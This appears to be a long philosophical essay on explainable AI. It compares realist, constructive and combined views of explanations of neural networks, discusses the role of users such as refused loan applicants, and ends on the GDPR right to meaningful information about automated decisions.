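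Oh also replies to Rudin that a readable model only approximates the world, just as a surrogate only approximates a network, so anyone who accepts readable models should accept surrogates too. But if a bank decides by a readable checklist, the checklist is an exact account of why it refused someone, even if it predicts repayment badly. A surrogate can be wrong both about how the network reached its decision and about who will repay. Oh's defence covers only scientific research, where experiments can correct a misleading explanation, and a loan applicant has no such protection. Oh also acknowledges that bounded factivity doesn't yet have measurable criteria, so nobody can say how false an explanation can be and still be acceptable.

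*Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism to neural networks. This view holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, which fit everything people can observe, and that accepting a theory doesn't require believing what it says about unobservable things. When two theories are equally adequate, scientists may choose the more useful one. Müller and colleagues require a theory of a network to fit all the outputs collected so far, to predict new ones well enough, and to be easy to revise.

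Their program, CoBoT, builds such a theory out of boxes. For each input, an attribution method picks out the few features that mattered most, and CoBoT places the input in a box defined by ranges of those features. A box for the bank might cover incomes between 20,000 and 30,000 with debts under 5,000, and carry the label "approve". If a new input falls into a box with the wrong label, CoBoT breaks up the box and merges the pieces again without contradictions. In a test on a network that sorted abalone (a shellfish) into three classes, CoBoT used integrated gradients to choose the features, processed 1,671 examples and ended with 72 boxes, which matched the network's answer for 87 per cent of new examples. With LIME and up to four features per box, 13 boxes matched it for 98 per cent.

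Those figures overstate how well the boxes predict. To find the right set of boxes for a new example, CoBoT needs the attribution, and in Müller and colleagues' algorithm the attribution method takes the network's answer as an input. The 98 per cent figure therefore relies on the network's own answers. The choice of attribution method is also a matter of convenience. On a breast cancer dataset where LIME gave no usable explanation for 56 per cent of the examples, Müller and colleagues simply recommend integrated gradients.

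Müller and colleagues class agreement with the network's internal reasoning as a pragmatic virtue, something a theory may have because users want it. That makes sense if the reasoning is unobservable, as they say. But people can read every activation in a network they have access to. If activations count as observations, an explanation must match the network's internal steps to be empirically adequate, and the constructive empiricist has to meet much the same standard as the realist. The boxes are empirically adequate only for the inputs, outputs and attributions that Müller and colleagues chose to observe.

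### Weak and strong understanding

In June 2026 Oh and Helen Jin set a limit to what such explanations can achieve, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They write the situation as a chain:

phenomenon f ← model h ← explanation g

The model approximates the phenomenon and the explanation approximates the model. On the strong reading, a reliable model with a faithful explanation shows how the phenomenon actually works. On the weak reading, it shows only how the phenomenon might possibly work, which gives scientists a hypothesis to investigate. Oh and Jin reject the strong reading, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

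1. Reliability depends only on whether the model's predictions match the outcomes.
2. Faithfulness depends only on whether the explanation matches the model.
3. Two models can both predict every outcome although only one of them works as the phenomenon works.
4. Each of these models can have a perfectly faithful explanation.
5. So perfect reliability and perfect faithfulness are compatible with a false account of the phenomenon.
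6. So they can't, on their own, justify an account of how the phenomenon works.

The two sorting programs illustrate the third step. If a natural process sorted items by inserting each one into its place, a network that repeatedly swapped the smallest remaining item forward would still predict every result. A perfect explanation of how the network sorts would then be wrong as an explanation of the natural process.

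Real cases can be hard to detect well before that extreme. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied networks that diagnosed a viral infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. The images of sick and healthy people came from different sources, which used different markers. Testing at new hospitals exposed the problem, because the networks lost about half their performance there. Oh and Jin imagine a feature that accompanies the disease everywhere, such as the way sick patients lie for the X-ray. More data of the same kind would never expose a network's reliance on that feature. Someone would have to alter an image or find a ward where every patient lies the same way, and would need to know something about the disease to think of doing so.

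The first five steps seem right, but the sixth sets a high standard for evidence. Oh and Jin argue that credentials a scientist would have even if their belief were false can't justify that belief when it is true. But most evidence can also turn up when the belief it supports is false. A good medical test sometimes comes back positive for a healthy person, yet a positive result still gives a doctor a reason to believe that the patient is ill. Suppose half of all candidate models work as the disease works, and that 90 per cent of these pass a test at a new hospital, against 30 per cent of the others. Passing the test then raises the probability that a model works as the disease works from 50 to 75 per cent, so reliability can be evidence about structure.

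Oh and Jin could answer that the 90 and 30 per cent come from outside the chain, since only someone who knows about X-rays and hospitals could estimate them. That is true, and it justifies the words "on their own", but it also makes the conclusion more modest, because hardly any evidence in science supports a theory without background knowledge. Oh and Jin accept that even the weak reading needs outside support, without which an explanation only describes an instrument. So the two readings differ mainly in how much outside evidence they need. Oh and Jin leave open whether any amount of it could justify the strong reading. The caffeine experiments that Boge and Mosig propose would be a way to find out.

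Both readings concern the phenomenon, such as a disease, rather than the network. Someone who wants to know why the bank's network refused a loan can instead treat the network as the phenomenon and LIME's line as the model. By the same argument, a surrogate that matches the network's outputs supports only a claim about how the network might work. But outside evidence of how it does work is much easier to get here than in medicine, because researchers can intervene on the network itself.

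## Can an explanation be both a mechanism and a construction?

People choose what an explanation of a network covers, which terms it uses and how much it leaves out. On the view that an explanation is both a mechanism and a construction, the network still determines whether the explanation is right. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a version of this idea for beliefs, and linguists have recently applied it to language models. In a separate, statistical version, an explanation is something researchers estimate from data about the network.

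### What makes a pattern real

Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs exist. Jerry Fodor took them to be real structures in the brain, while Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs with something better. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) takes a position in between. People successfully predict each other's actions by attributing beliefs, so there must be some pattern for them to exploit, and the paper proposes a test of whether a pattern is real.

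According to Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Take a picture made of 900 dots that form black and white bars, with a few dots of the wrong colour. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits (yes-or-no values). Sending the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions takes fewer. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one dot, so nine wrong dots add only 90 bits. If 450 randomly chosen dots are wrong, the list takes 4,500 bits and the rule saves nothing. Giving the picture a short name doesn't help, because a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names about 900 bits long.

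The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows how such a pattern can exist alongside a complete account of the parts. It takes place on a grid of cells, each either on or off. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on, and otherwise it is off. That rule predicts everything that happens, but some arrangements are worth naming. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. One can find where a glider will be after 400 steps by applying the rule to every cell of a 200-by-200 grid 400 times, which takes 16 million calculations, or by dividing 400 by 4 and moving the glider 100 cells along the diagonal. The shortcut fails if the glider runs into other cells that are on.

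The word "glider" isn't in the rule. People introduced it to save themselves work, but they can't make a glider turn left by redefining the word. Roughly ten trillion cells could form a computer that plays chess. Someone who recognised it as a chess computer could predict the next arrangement of cells, with some risk of error, by working out a good chess move.

How much error to tolerate is also a choice. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects to be wrong often, while Brown uses a complicated rule and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Both can get rich, and Jones may even earn more, because the simple rule leaves time for more bets. Engineers also accept some error for simplicity when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

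### Grammar as a real pattern

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, apply this idea to grammar. Nobody gives a language model a rule for making verbs agree with their subjects. Yet in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", GPT-2 nearly always gives the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one, even though the nearest noun is singular. The agreement rule predicts this in one line, while a record of the activations would be far longer. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that linguistic structure is a real pattern, whether people are born with it or learn it from statistics.

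In a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's article, the philosopher Raphaël Millière agrees with them overall but objects that many stable statistical regularities would count as real patterns. (McAllister raises a similar problem about science in general, asking how anyone can tell which of the many patterns in data are evidence of a phenomenon.) Because linguists traditionally take a grammar to describe steps as well as results, Millière singles out algorithms as a special class of real patterns, those that hold up under intervention.

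For example, if a model stores whether the subject is singular or plural and uses this to choose the verb, an interchange intervention that copies "singular" from "The key to the cabinet" into "The keys to the cabinet" should switch the verb from "are" to "is". Millière would allow only fairly simple maps between the algorithm and the activations, and require the algorithm to predict what happens under new interventions and with unfamiliar inputs.

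Nefdt and Ladyman, in *The language of real patterns*, connect real patterns with modal structure, which concerns what could or must happen as well as what did. In their commentary *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, they call language models good models of some aspects of language to the extent that they capture this structure. They also use the Game of Life, where a simple rule produces complicated patterns, to ask whether Futrell and Mahowald have applied the idea backwards.

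Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life, because linguistic theory is a high-level account of a messy underlying reality. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. Probably nothing in their heads consistently corresponds to that belief, but attributing it to them still helps predict what they will do. Futrell and Mahowald think grammar may be real in the same way, without matching any single mechanism. They are also less confident than Millière that interventions will reveal clean algorithms, because networks and brains spread their computations over many parts and often only approximate a function.

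The Game of Life may be the better comparison for a trained network. Each unit follows a simple rule, and the complexity is in the weights, much as the complexity of Life is in the starting arrangement. A complete low-level account therefore exists, and researchers want to find the higher-level patterns, the network's equivalent of Life's gliders. Only Millière's class of patterns would make an explanation a mechanism as well as a construction. The grammar rule for *a* and *an*, for instance, is a real pattern in English speech but need not be a mechanism.

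### Does "real" mean more than "useful"?

Dennett argues that a pattern is useful because it is real, whereas Richard Rorty held that the pattern of beliefs exists only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett's example is a sailor off the coast of Maine, who does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart represents the coast accurately. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but people have made money from them only by selling horoscopes, not by betting on them. On Dennett's view, a pattern can also be real before anyone has noticed it, and so before it is useful to anyone.

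A real pattern may still reveal little about what produced it. Dennett made similar pictures of bars in two ways. One program printed perfect bars and added random errors. Another scattered dots around five centres to form blurred bands, then gradually sharpened them by repeatedly picking a tiny window and recolouring its dots to match the majority. "Five black bars, with some noise" describes both results well, although only the first program contained a rule for drawing bars.

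So it matters which data contain the pattern. Even an excellent short description of a network's outputs is compatible with many mechanisms. To support a claim about internal steps, the data must include activations and the effects of interventions. A description of these data must also pass the test of length.

But activations need interpreting, and an interpreter can supply the pattern they think they have found. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, imagines a mind-reader who knows German and examines someone who doesn't. The mind-reader could piece together the person's reactions to various combinations of letters into a consistent response to German verbs, but the knowledge of German would be the mind-reader's own. Millhouse (2021) suggests a stricter criterion than Dennett's: if a physical system really has a pattern, a short program should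 be able to compute the interpretation that reveals it. This would count against the elaborate non-linear maps that fitted algorithms to untrained networks. Under this criterion, "real" means more than "useful", but it is still a matter of degree, because someone has to decide how short the program must be.

### Choosing the questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the combined reading a mathematical form. It treats every explanation as a surrogate model, including explanations that describe a network's internal parts. A researcher first makes three choices:

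- **μ**, the questions that the explanation should answer and how much each one counts, such as "What would the output be if unit A were 1?"
- **E**, the permitted explanations, such as circuits or linear formulas
- **D**, the measure of error when a prediction differs from what the network does

For a list of separate questions, the error of an explanation e is

L(e) = Σ μ(q) × D(N(q), e(q))

Here the sum runs over the questions q, N(q) is what the network does, and e(q) is what the explanation predicts. The weights μ(q) add up to 1, so L(e) is an average error. The best explanation is the member of E with the lowest L. Its error, called the residual risk, shows whether any of the permitted explanations is good.

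Suppose the bank's network approves anyone with a high income or large savings. Of ten applicants, six have only a high income, one has only large savings, one has both and two have neither. E contains just two rules, "it approves high incomes" and "it approves large savings". D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

| Question about each applicant | Error of the income rule | Error of the savings rule |
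|---|---|---|
| What does the network decide? | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| What would it decide if the applicant had large savings? | 0.3 | 0 |

The income rule is better for the first question, because it is wrong only about the applicant who has only savings. The savings rule is better for the second, because the network would approve everyone, while the income rule would predict three refusals. A manager who wants to forecast approvals might ask the first question, and an applicant deciding whether to save might ask the second. They get different explanations, but neither person can change which rule has the lower error for their question.

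If E also contained the rule "it approves high incomes *or* large savings", that rule would have no error for either question. The manager and the applicant disagree here only because E allows one condition per rule.

Several existing measures fit the same formula. For example, interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the questions are interchange interventions and each wrong prediction has a loss of 1. A network that matches its causal model on 26 of 32 interventions has an L of 6/32. The accuracy of a linear probe also fits, but its questions involve no interventions.

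### Can a researcher choose the winner in advance?

If E contains only one explanation, that explanation is selected. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that the framework does not prevent this. It asks researchers to report the residual risk, and to report E so that readers can treat the restriction to E as an assumption instead of a finding.

A low residual risk is reassuring only if the questions are hard enough. In the earlier case, all the low-income applicants live in the same few postcodes. A bank whose network decides purely by postcode could leave postcodes out of E, ask only about real applicants and report that low income explains every refusal, with a residual risk of zero. An auditor should therefore insist on choosing some of the questions, such as what would happen if an applicant moved house.

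However, researchers can have good reasons to restrict E. People can keep only a handful of interacting parts in mind, so a researcher who wants to help them understand a network has to leave out explanations too long to follow.

### What has a tie found?

Sometimes several explanations share the lowest error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, and the finding is then what they have in common. In the two-path network, where A and B each copy the input, the explanations "A", "B" and "A and B" tie when judged by behaviour alone. All three correctly imply that the input reaches the output through at least one of these units. But if the maps are so flexible that every algorithm for a task fits, the algorithms may have nothing in common except the task, in which case the researcher has learned nothing about the steps the network takes.

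A tie may also result from a limited set of experiments. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same. Only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. They argue that identifiability concerns what researchers can reliably recover by interacting with a model, not what exists inside it.

Dennett goes further and argues that some ties could be permanent. Brown and Jones might attribute different beliefs and desires to Ella. Each predicts her behaviour well over the years, but they disagree about particular cases, such as whether she will order steak or lobster, and each treats the other's successes as noise. There may be no deeper fact about which beliefs and desires are really hers. Donald Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales understates the problem, because the two scales never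 give conflicting predictions.

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in 2001 that, in a theory of patterns called computational mechanics, the optimal description is unique, apart from cases with zero probability. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of Dennett's essays, mentions this proof, but the reviewer declines to say what it means for Dennett. The proof probably doesn't rule out Dennett's ties, because it concerns the simplest of the descriptions that predict as well as possible, whereas Jones and Brown each give up some accuracy to keep their patterns manageable.

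Dennett accepts that anyone who studied Ella's brain closely enough could predict her choice better than either Brown or Jones. Researchers can study a network that closely, so interventions should settle many disagreements about which steps it carries out. Disagreements about what a language model "believes" may last longer, because they need not be about any particular step.

### Objections from both sides

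A realist can object that the formula already presupposes the mechanism, because it assumes there is a fact, N(q), about what the network would do under every intervention. Someone who asked all the possible questions would then seem to be looking for the mechanism itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies, without rejecting realism, that a realist who wants the true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

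The formula also suggests a stronger reply. If researchers ask every question and permit every explanation, no explanation can beat an exact copy of the network, which has an error of zero. Nobody disputes that this copy is the mechanism, but nobody can follow it. To get a smaller explanation, people have to decide which details to ignore. Williams and colleagues argue that when a larger autoencoder splits a feature into narrower ones, this is a problem only for someone who assumes that one level of detail must be correct. A realist can accept that the broad and the narrow features are both in the network and were there before anyone looked. The remaining dispute is whether either has a special status.

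Pragmatists see no point in asking whether an explanation is true if it lets engineers control a model. One reason to ask is that an explanation that has worked so far may stop working. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe detects a concept accurately, but pushing the activations in the probe's direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. In other cases, removing a circuit suppresses a behaviour in the original tests, but the circuit is unreliable on different kinds of input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness, like any other test, needs a comparison with random networks.

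An explanation can therefore be "true" in a modest sense if it would predict what the network does for every question within its scope, including questions nobody has tried. Pragmatists who want an explanation to keep working need at least that, but the formula doesn't cover everything they care about. The framework excludes usability studies, which aim to find out what people understand, so an explanation can have the lowest error in E without helping anyone.

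### What each reading predicts

The three readings lead to different expectations about what several teams would find if they independently explained the same network.

| Reading | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | As evidence grows, teams with different aims and methods arrive at the same parts and steps, or at translations of them | Incompatible explanations survive every intervention that anyone can devise |
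| Constructive | Explanations differ with their purpose, and matching the internal steps more closely doesn't by itself make one more useful | Of two explanations that have been equally useful, the one that matches the internal steps keeps working in new situations and the other fails |
| Combined | Teams that make the same choices of μ, E and D find the same best explanation, or the same tie, while different choices can lead to different winners | Teams make the same choices, collect plenty of data and still report different results |

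The work on modular addition partly fits both the realist and the combined predictions. Later researchers kept the beginning and end of the original account, as a realist would expect. They revised the middle partly because they compared groups of neurons instead of single ones, so the choice of unit also mattered. The sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds are harder to reconcile with the combined reading, because many features changed even though the choices were the same. Its defenders can answer that the features were tied and that the recurring subspace was the real finding.

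That answer is reasonable, but it shows that the combined reading can be hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute almost any disagreement to a tie or to a difference in the teams' choices. The prediction is a serious test only if the teams state μ, E and D before they start, along with which differences between explanations they will ignore.

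## What part does the user play in an explanation?

In the framework of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the users of an explanation matter only through the questions a researcher asks on their behalf. Other researchers give users a larger part but disagree about how large. Suppose the bank has an account of why its network refused an applicant. The literature contains four views of how that account relates to the applicant or any other user.

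| The user is | The explanation succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Absent | It fits the network |
| A receiver | It is correct, and someone has adapted it to what the user wants to know |
| A judge | The user comes to understand the network or its decision |
| A co-author | A useful interpretation comes out of the user's own work with the network and the tools |

### Explanations without a user

Much mechanistic work deliberately leaves the user out. Geiger and colleagues' interchange-intervention accuracy does not depend on whether anyone understands the explanation, and Nanda and colleagues likewise judged their account of modular addition by the network's error.

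Researchers have a good reason not to judge an explanation by whether users approve of it. People can prefer saliency maps that hardly depend on what the network has learned, as they did with Guided Grad-CAM. If approval counted, such maps would score well. Researchers can measure an explanation's fit to the network without asking for anyone's approval, and another team can repeat the measurement.

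The test doesn't involve people, but a researcher still chooses the variables, writes the labels and decides how much detail a reader can take. The reader they imagine is often another researcher. Páez complains that many AI researchers build explanatory models for themselves instead of for the intended users. Miller (2017) makes the same complaint in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He compares the situation to inmates running an asylum, because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a lay user will find helpful.

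### Adapting an explanation to its receiver

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He found that people ask contrastive questions. They usually want to know why something happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil.

Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of small animals. In its simplified table, a bee has five eyes, four wings and a stinger, a fly has five eyes and two wings, and a beetle has two eyes and two wings. If a user asks why the program labelled a picture "bee" instead of "beetle", the number of eyes is part of the answer. If the user asks why the program labelled the same picture "bee" instead of "fly", the number of eyes is irrelevant, because both have five.

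People also pick one or two causes from a great many, and they choose ones that the listener doesn't already know. Slugoski and colleagues asked volunteers to explain why a boy called George had assaulted someone after a school fight. The volunteers tended to mention the circumstances if they thought the listener already knew about George's character, and his character if they thought the listener knew the circumstances. Irrelevant details can weaken the effect of relevant ones. When Tetlock and Boettger had people predict a student's grades from weekly hours of study, either 3 or 31, adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme. A bank that lists forty factors may therefore weaken the effect of the one that mattered. Miller adds that causes usually explain better than probabilities do, so "most people like you default" is an unsatisfying answer unless the bank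 can say why they default.

Miller follows the psychologist Denis Hilton in dividing explanation into two stages. The explainer first diagnoses the cause and then conveys it to someone. This makes the user a receiver, because the explainer establishes the facts before adapting the explanation to the user.

Halpern and Pearl formalised this idea, as Miller describes. They represent a person's knowledge as the set of situations the person considers possible, and an explanation supplies facts that rule some of them out until the cause is clear. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income, and its records put an applicant's debts at 45 per cent. An applicant who knows that figure but not the rule needs to be told the rule, while one who knows the rule but believes the figure is 35 per cent needs to be told what is in the records. The explanations differ because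 the listeners know different things, but both are true of the same decision, so a realist has no reason to object.

The two stages are connected, because the foil determines which causes the explainer searches for and so gives the user influence before the diagnosis begins. Miller also wants users to be able to argue back, and draws on the philosopher Douglas Walton's rules for explanatory dialogues. In Walton's closing stage, the explainer asks new questions to check whether the listener has understood. The user is therefore quite active in Miller's account, but asking about something doesn't make it a cause.

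### Different questions for different people

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) adapts explanations to people's jobs rather than their individual minds. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all of its relevant elements. A network can then be opaque to an applicant but not to an engineer, or the other way round, and Zednik prefers to speak of many black box problems.

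Tomsett and colleagues listed six roles people can have in relation to a machine-learning system, using a loan system as their example. Zednik matches these roles to questions about the system drawn from Marr's levels. *What* and *why* questions belong to the computational level, *how* questions to the algorithmic level, and *where* questions to the implementation level.

| Role | Person at the bank | Main question | Example of an answer |
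|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Clerk who enters the data | What? | Birth dates go in as year, month, day, and a risk value comes out |
| Executor | Employee who decides on the loan | Why? | A value of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why? | A low income led to the refusal |
| Data-subject | Earlier customer in the training data | Why? | The system learned from your income and repayments |
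| Examiner | Regulator | Why? | The system associates a foreign birthplace with risk |
| Creator | Engineer | How and where? | These internal categories lead to a high risk value |

An answer to a how-question can be useful only to an engineer. Hupkes and colleagues asked how a network works out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). After reading the 3, the network should hold −1 if it solves the inner bracket first, or 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 if it removes the brackets as it goes, changing signs where necessary. Probe results fitted the second method better.

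Zednik calls the elements in all these answers equally "real" and the explanations equally legitimate, though not equally useful to any one person. On this realist view, many accounts of the same network are true, and people in different roles need different ones.

Zednik also claims that people can answer why-questions by examining the world instead of the network's internals. In an old and probably invented story, an army trains a network to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It succeeds only because the photographs show friendly tanks in sunshine and enemy tanks under cloud. The explanation refers to the weather, which is outside the network. But someone still has to test the network, perhaps with a picture of an enemy tank in sunshine, to find out that it responds to clouds and not to tanks.

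A person's role is at best a rough guide to the explanation they need. If a clerk typed an applicant's birth date in the wrong order, the applicant needs the operator's answer. An applicant who suspects discrimination is asking the examiner's question. Zednik acknowledges that people in the same role can differ, but sets those differences aside. According to Zednik, applicants' personal data belong to them, while the processes that handle the data belong to the company. This is the reason for not giving applicants answers to how-questions, and it has little to do with what they could understand.

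### Understanding as the test

Páez, who would also relax the requirement that explanations be true, argues that researchers have started looking for explanations too early. He thinks they should first settle what it means for a person to understand a model or a decision, because otherwise the search has no clear goal.

Páez contrasts AI with science. A physics student can become an expert and master the best explanations in the field, but nobody expects a parole officer or a doctor who uses a network to become a computer scientist, so their understanding and the engineer's will remain incomparable. On this view, there is no single best explanation that a communicator could simplify for everyone else. Trust also depends on the user. To trust a network is to decide to act on its output, and two doctors with the same accurate model and clear explanation may reasonably decide differently if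 one is more averse to risk.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) defines explainability as a process in which people reason about transparent insights into a system, using their background knowledge in a particular context, and come to understand it. A decision tree with three questions and one with thousands of branches are both transparent, since anyone can inspect every branch, but only the small one is likely to lead to understanding. Sokol and Flach therefore want studies of explanation methods to prioritize measuring the understanding that the intended audience gains.

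There are also two kinds of understanding, which they illustrate with a light switch. Someone who knows that flipping the switch turns on the bulb has a functional understanding, which is enough for using the light. Someone who knows that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats the filament has a structural understanding, which also helps with other circuits. The kind of understanding an explanation should provide depends on what the person has to do.

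A user can be sure they understand an explanation and still be wrong. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that their income was too low, and the applicant concludes that another 5,000 a year would have been enough. The bank runs the network again with the higher income, and the result is still a refusal. The applicant has misunderstood, even if they found the explanation satisfying. A test of understanding therefore has to compare the user's answers with the network's actual outputs.

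Sokol and Flach's definition allows for a check against the network, because the reasoning has to start from insights into the actual system. They also warn that explanations added after training can be unfaithful to it. Páez needs a similar check, because only a comparison with the network could show whether false models give people indirect access to facts, as Páez hopes. So even if the user judges an explanation, it must also fit the network.

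### A user who helps to make the explanation

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) describes "comprehensible" systems, which output symbols that users can use to build their own explanations. It regards these systems as a step toward "truly explainable" ones, which would do the reasoning themselves and leave no final step to a person.

Fabio Morreale, Joan Serrà and Yuki Mitsufuji, researchers at Sony AI, think that no such system is possible. In *Emergent, not Immanent*, which they presented at a conference on human-computer interaction in 2026, they attribute three assumptions to mainstream XAI:

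1. The thing to be explained exists within the model.
2. People can discover at least some of it.
3. The tools and the person doing the explaining have a negligible effect on it.

They call a meaning "immanent" if it is in the model before anyone interprets it, and "emergent" if it arises only when a model, a person, a tool and a context come together. They hold that interpretations are emergent. Their view goes further than the paradigm that Mattioli and colleagues call interpretivist, in which an explanation exists in a human mind, because they don't place it in the mind alone.

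Their argument rests on agential realism, a theory by the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad that begins with an experiment on light. When particles of light pass through two narrow slits one at a time, they build up bright and dark bands on a screen, as waves would. If the experimenter measures which slit each particle goes through, the bands disappear. The physicist Niels Bohr concluded that neither "wave" nor "particle" fully describes light, and that what people observe depends on the measuring equipment.

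Barad extends this conclusion to knowledge in general. For Barad, an observer and an object become separate only in the act of observing. Barad calls this *intra-action*, because "interaction" implies that the two were already separate. The *apparatus*, which is the equipment together with the practices that surround it, draws a boundary called an *agential cut* that makes some things visible and hides others. A probe for parts of speech makes such a cut, since it can find nouns and verbs but nothing that its designers didn't think to look for. Morreale and colleagues also call interpretation *material-discursive*, meaning that it takes both things and words. For example, the coloured pixels of a heatmap become an interpretation only when someone says that the network has learned to associate the highlighted region with cats.

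### Lenses, mirrors and waves

Morreale and colleagues then use three images from optics to discuss the main XAI methods. A lens gives a sharp view of something already there, while a mirror gives a distorted view of it. In diffraction, Barad's name for the third way of seeing, waves that pass through an opening spread out and overlap, and their pattern depends on the whole arrangement.

| Methods | Image | Reason for the comparison |
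|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, relevance propagation, and influence functions (which estimate how much each training example affected an output) | Lens | Researchers treat the scores as a direct view of what is in the model |
| SHAP, and methods that mask or alter the input | Mirror | The scores are simplified estimates of what is in the model |
| LIME and circuits | Mirror, after people have reshaped the object | People study a simplified stand-in and then interpret that |
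| Counterfactual, contrastive and interactive methods | Waves | The user's questions and changes help to determine the result |

Morreale and colleagues criticize LIME and circuits most harshly. They call the hand-made groups of features in a replacement model approximations of approximations. One published group is labelled "Michael Jordan", but some of its features respond more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. They conclude that such work ends up describing what the simplifications produced, not the original model.

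They write the wave image as a formula:

δᵢ = D(M, Aᵢ, Hᵢ, Cᵢ)

Here M is the model, A the apparatus, H the human and C the context, and δ is the result of one combination of them. An explanation comes from overlaying many such results and looking at where they reinforce or cancel each other. The human also changes in the process, for example by learning to see new distinctions.

Morreale and colleagues imagine an interface for a program that composes music from written descriptions. A developer who wants to know what the program associates with the word "sacred" changes the description to "religious", or excludes the training music from one region, and several users note how the results differ. They might find that the program associates "sacred" with organs and choirs only when the training music includes a particular region. A lawyer compares several methods for finding the training song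 that contributed most to a new piece. A musician looks for passages where probes give conflicting results about whether the strings carry the melody, the accompaniment or background texture. The interface shows these conflicting results instead of averaging them, so that the musician can revise the categories.

These are sketches. Morreale and colleagues describe their framework as mainly conceptual, and they have not evaluated the proposals in a full working system.

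### Was anything there before anyone looked?

Of the three assumptions, the one about negligible effects is often false. The choice of baseline changes an integrated-gradients score, and a new random seed changes many of an autoencoder's features. However, the researchers Morreale and colleagues criticise frequently say so themselves. For example, those who trace circuits admit that a replacement model may not have learned the same mechanisms as the original.

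The first assumption can be true even if the third is false. Suppose a cup holds 100 grams of water at 60 degrees, and someone puts in a thermometer at 20 degrees that absorbs as much heat as 5 grams of water would. The thermometer cools the water and reads about 58.1. The tool has changed what the observer sees, but the water had a temperature beforehand, and anyone who knows the thermometer's starting temperature and how much heat it absorbs can calculate that the water was at 60 degrees.

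Barad would answer that the experiment with light is different, because there was no definite fact about which slit the light went through for the measurement to disturb. Physicists still disagree about this. Either way, a neural network gives no similar reason for doubt, because reading an activation copies a number and leaves the original unchanged. The network produces the same output whether a researcher records every activation or none.

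Morreale and colleagues could accept all this and reply that they are talking about meanings, not numbers. They say there is no stable "edge detector" neuron, only an activation that seems related to edges given what people already know. This is their strongest point, since labels do come from people. But the Michael Jordan example counts against the stronger claim that nothing constrains the label in advance. Their evidence that the label fits badly is that the features respond more strongly to other things, which was a fact about the model before anyone chose a label.

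Their formula supports the same conclusion, because M is one of its inputs. If δ stayed the same when M was replaced with a network of random weights, the result would reflect the tools and the people rather than the model. Morreale and colleagues offer the formula only as a complement to their words, so it would be unfair to rely on it heavily. They also say that an explanation gains credibility when different methods repeatedly converge on it. Convergence is good evidence if the methods are all responding to the same network, but weak evidence if they merely share a bias, as an edge detector and some saliency maps do.

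They also borrow an argument from the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, who holds that human and machine abstractions have no common standard, so people who look inside a network may find nothing they can translate into human terms. This argument fits poorly with the emergent view, though, because it depends on the machine having abstractions of its own whether or not anyone interprets them.

The ethical part of the paper holds up best, and it doesn't need Barad's theory of reality. Whoever designs a tool decides what it shows and what it leaves out, as a bank does when it omits postcodes from the permitted explanations. Morreale and colleagues want people to answer for such decisions. They also point out that seeing how a system works is of little use to someone who has no power to challenge it.

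### What a refused applicant can demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law that has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect someone. Where it allows such decisions, the person affected can often demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Under Article 15, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

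For years nobody was sure what this phrase required, or whether it created a right to an explanation. Zednik suggested in 2019 that "logic" should mean the regularities in the world that the system had learned, such as a link between low income and missed payments.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered this question in a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU had already held in 2023 that such a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

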